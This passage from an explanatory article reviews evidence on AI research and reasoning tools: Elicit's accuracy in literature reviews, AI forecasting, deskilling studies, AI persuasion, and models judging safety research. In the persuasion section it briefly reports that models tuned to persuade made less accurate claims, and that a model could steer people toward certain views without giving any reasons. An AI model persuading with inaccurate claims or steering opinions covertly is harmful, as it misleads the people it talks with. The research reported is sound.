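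The weakness is in combining the judgements. A forecaster who treats drought, food prices and unrest as three separate risks will underestimate the chance of getting all three at once, because each makes the next more likely. Listing more risks doesn't fix this. Stuhlmüller hopes eventually for something like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess by searching through possible moves. But AlphaZero knew the rules of chess and could play millions of games against itself, and nobody can rerun events in Kenya to learn from them in the same way.

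### What is still only proposed

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 tools that its researchers think near-term AI could make possible. A few partly exist. X has AI-written notes, for instance, though Forethought wants them on all content, and the assistants' research modes can already prepare something like its "deep briefings". Many of the others are still mostly ideas:

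- **Rhetoric highlighting** would mark sentences in an article that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the study they cite.
- **Guardian angels** would run in the background and warn users who are about to do something they might regret, such as sending a furious email at midnight.
- **Automated negotiation** would let each side tell a neutral AI what it really wants, so that the AI could find a deal without revealing either side's secrets.
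- **Confidential monitoring** would let an AI inspect sensitive information and report only whether someone had kept an agreement.

The last two could matter a lot for treaties on AI, but they may also be the hardest to get people to use. Two rival governments would both have to trust the AI in the middle, as well as whoever trained it and whoever owns the computer it runs on. A guardian angel has a milder version of this problem, because it needs to read its user's email to be useful. Forethought says these are early sketches and expects some of the real tools to look quite different.

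### Would the market have built them anyway?

Stuhlmüller invited his audience to question whether all this would "just happen automatically as a result of AI progress", and said he wouldn't want to work on it if the idea was wrong. For tools that search and summarise research, the answer now looks like yes. OpenEvidence, which uses AI to answer clinicians' medical questions for free and earns its money mainly from advertising, was valued at $15 billion in a September 2026 funding round, according to Sacra, a site that researches private companies. The round raised $250 million, about eight times as much as Elicit's two rounds combined. IQVIA, a large contractor to the drug industry, sells its own literature-review system. *IQVIA Literature AI Platform for Scientific Literature Reviews* (Katevatis, 2026) promotes the system in much the same terms used to promote Elicit.

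The best reply is that philanthropy paid for Elicit years before this market existed, and the early start shaped what the company sells. Elicit was releasing features in 2021, when language models were poor and few investors were interested. It still puts unusual effort into making each step checkable, and drug companies have a commercial reason to want this. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D* points out that a badly chosen drug target can look fine for three to five years and cost several hundred million dollars before a trial exposes it. But if customers want checkable steps this much, other companies will eventually sell them too. Philanthropy probably brought this kind of tool forward by a few years, which has some value if time is short.

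The objection is much weaker for tools that help everyone a little, but not enough for anyone to pay for them. A public record of how often politicians' claims hold up would help voters, but few voters and no politicians would subscribe to it. Community Notes avoids this problem because X runs the system and volunteers rate the notes. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system, so platforms evidently have their own reasons to adopt this kind of tool, but no company has an obvious reason to pay for a neutral treaty monitor.

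A lack of paying customers can also mean that people don't want the tool, and a grant can pay for software that nobody uses. Public tests of AI models are a safer choice for a funder because they need very few users. Stuhlmüller would like one test of whether ChatGPT is biased in favour of OpenAI, and another of whether events a model rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If the first test showed a bias, OpenAI would have a reason to fix it even if most ChatGPT users never heard of the test.

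## Do these tools make people reason better?

AI research tools can be judged on three questions: whether their output is accurate, whether people do better while using them, and whether people reason better afterwards without them. The answers can differ. A pupil gets more sums right with a calculator, for example, but may do worse than before when it is taken away. Independent researchers have tested Elicit's accuracy several times. The experiments on people mostly used general chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about Elicit.

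### How much does Elicit miss?

The hardest test for a research assistant is a systematic review, a study that searches for, screens and combines all the research on a question by a fixed, published method. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and a tool flags 95 of the relevant ones along with 490 others. Its recall, the share of relevant studies it flags, is 95%. Its precision, the share of flagged studies that are relevant, is 95 out of 585, or about 16%.

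Despite the low precision, the reviewer now has 585 abstracts to read instead of 5,000, and she can throw out the 490 irrelevant ones herself. The five missing studies are a bigger problem because she will never see them. If they are the ones that found serious side effects, her review could make a dangerous drug look safe.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit against four recent reviews, about vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. In February and March 2025 they entered each review's question into the paid version of Elicit and adjusted its screening criteria to match the review's. Elicit found an average of 39.5% of the studies the human reviewers had included, with a range of 25.5% to 69.2%. The original searches found an average of 94.5%.

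Across the four cases, Elicit kept 81 of the 206 eligible studies. For each question, it screened only the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant. This left out 91 eligible studies, and the screening then rejected another 34. Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit was searching, contained 76 of the 91, so the main fault was in the ranking, not the coverage. One of the rejected studies met every criterion but scored 4.8, and Elicit accepted only scores above 4.8. Elicit also accepted nine papers from before 2015 for a review that excluded them.

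Lau and Golder also report that Elicit's precision averaged 41.8%, against 7.55% for the reviewers' original searches. Elicit's figure was measured after screening and the reviewers' before it, so the two aren't directly comparable. Before screening, about 115 of Elicit's 2,000 papers (6%) were eligible, close to the reviewers' figure. The gain in precision therefore came from the automatic screening, which also removed 30% of the eligible studies it screened.

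The reviewers' 94.5% is also a little high, because it leaves out any studies that both they and Elicit missed. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had overlooked, including four fertility trials that the two main medical databases didn't list. This makes it useful as a second search, though poor as the only one. Elicit has since enlarged its index and added research agents, so its recall may well be better now.

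### Copying facts out of papers

Elicit does better at data extraction, which means taking the same facts from each paper, but its accuracy depends heavily on which fact it is extracting. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* tested it on 30 articles. It completely extracted the study design from all 30, the description of the participants from 28, and the variable the review was about from 22.

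Results on other papers were worse. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with a human reviewer on 20 randomised trials. Elicit's answer was equal to the human's in 20.7% of cases, contained more information in 29.3%, was only partly equal in 45.7% and deviated in 4.3%. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* tested Elicit on four reviews about glaucoma. Of Elicit's 1,274 answers, 51.4% were accurate, 13.7% lacked necessary detail, 22.4% were missing and 12.5% were wrong. ChatPDF, a simpler tool for asking questions about a document, was accurate more often (60.3%) but also wrong slightly more often (14.7%).

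A wrong number is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks just like a right one. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review about people who inject drugs, dealt with this by having one of three reviewers check everything Elicit extracted. Cognitive aids are supposed to be used this way, and checking can still save time because finding a number in a paper usually takes longer than confirming it. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and since these tests mostly treat the human answer as correct, some of Elicit's apparent errors may be the reviewers' own.

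### Forecasting with AI, and against it

Forecasting is a good test of reasoning because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts with the help of a language model. One group used an assistant instructed to follow the habits of very good forecasters. Another group used one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

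The assistant told to reason well and the one told to reason badly both improved people's forecasting accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. The first did better than the second only after the researchers dropped one unusual question, which they had not planned to do. So people forecast better with AI, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to sound reasoning methods. Perhaps any articulate partner makes people think for longer, or perhaps participants moved towards the assistant's forecasts, which were better than their own.

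AI models have since become much better forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI programs and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best programs. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score |
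|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals beat every program, so the best individual people are still ahead. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so a user who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect professional quality.

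This contest measures AI without people, whereas a cognitive aid is supposed to help a person who does the judging. If the AI is already as good as a professional, an ordinary user may forecast best by copying it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI to begin with. A forecaster who overrules the AI whenever it surprises her will reject good forecasts as well as bad ones.

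### Seven hours a week

Scientists are fairly sure that AI helps. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half used it every day. Most of the team work at Google, which sells AI to scientists, although the paper also reports problems.

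A survey like this relies on scientists guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating the effect.

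Saving time isn't evidence of better reasoning either. A scientist who reads twice as many summaries might notice a contradiction she would have missed, or might believe twice as many false claims. About 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. In another survey, cited by Issues in Science and Technology (2026), 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, but only 22% of those in the United States thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

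AI can also benefit individual scientists in a way that is bad for science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that AI increases the influence of the scientists who use it but narrows the range of what science studies. A survey asking scientists whether they had benefited from AI would not detect this narrowing, even if they all truthfully said yes.

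Usage records don't rely on people's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. All three work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. This is mildly reassuring, since they seem to look most carefully where their own knowledge matters. But the records don't show what they did with the answers to the other two-thirds, which they might have checked by hand or pasted straight into a paper.

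A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and scientists' productivity is not reliable evidence either way. MIT, where he did the work, reviewed it and now has "no confidence" in its data, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### When the tool is gone

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as when people stop remembering phone numbers because their phones store them. It is harmless if the tool is always there and always right. Someone who relies on an AI research assistant needs to keep enough skill to notice when it is wrong.

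In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths with or without AI and then took an exam without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, but scored 17% lower in the exam. Students with a tutoring version, which used hints written by teachers and avoided giving away answers, solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and did about as well in the exam.

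The tutoring design prevented the harm, but the students learned no more than they would have from practising alone, even though they did far better during practice. If researchers had measured only performance with the tool, it would have looked very successful.

Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and didn't finish significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

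Some evidence suggests that experts can lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

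None of these studies is about weighing evidence, which is what Elicit's users do. The closest is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 office workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. But these are self-reports, and cautious people may both trust AI less and think harder.

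Designers can make people think harder about an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some of their 199 participants wait for the advice, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with an explanation straight away, but they tended to like these designs least. A company that sells subscriptions will find it hard to ship the version its customers enjoy less, even if it is better for them.

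### Moving people towards the truth

Conversations with AI can weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, and then discuss it with a language model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The conversations didn't reduce belief in real conspiracies, which suggests that the evidence the model presented caused much of the drop.

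However, the researchers had told the model to argue against whatever theory a participant named, so it was usually arguing for the truth. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) describes what happens when the only aim is to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which people also want from a research assistant.

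Many political questions have no agreed answer, so it is hard to say whether a change of mind is an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares opinion changes after a conversation with AI to those after a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a cross-section of the public reads balanced briefings, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and organisers ask for their opinions before and after. The argument for using these polls as a standard is that participants learn about the topic and change their minds for reasons they accept.

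The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An AI could push people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by different means, such as flattery, and some kinds of influence could be better than deliberation. The researchers also advise developers against training models to match the polls. That seems wise, because a model could learn which views people usually reach in the polls and steer others toward them without giving any of the reasons.

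### Can AI tell good safety research from bad?

Ought hoped that reasoning tools would help with alignment research. This would require, in part, the ability to judge which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability at Anthropic in *TASTE*. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one clearly above the other, and asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better.

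Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and the other models were not distinguishable from chance. Some models' probabilities changed by as much as 25 percentage points when the same two proposals were shown in the opposite order.

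The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer. Fable 5 preferred the proposal that stuck closer to the question, while the researchers had instructions to disregard this. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

Working alone, the researchers also agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't change this overall, and agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident afterwards. Under the *TASTE* forum post, a commenter objected that the people had been allowed to discuss their answers but the models hadn't. One of the researchers conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of people who have talked it over.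 Another commenter estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, very little for a decision that could take up months of work.

Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over to this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Only Fable 5 consistently did better with more time to think, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

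AI seems much better at planning a study than at choosing one. On *TasteVal* (2026), which tests experiment design, the best model beat the human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to propose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work well but its concrete approaches badly. Some of the proposals that didn't match may be good ideas that nobody has tried. Still, a safety researcher in late 2026 would do better to choose her own question and then ask an AI how to test it.
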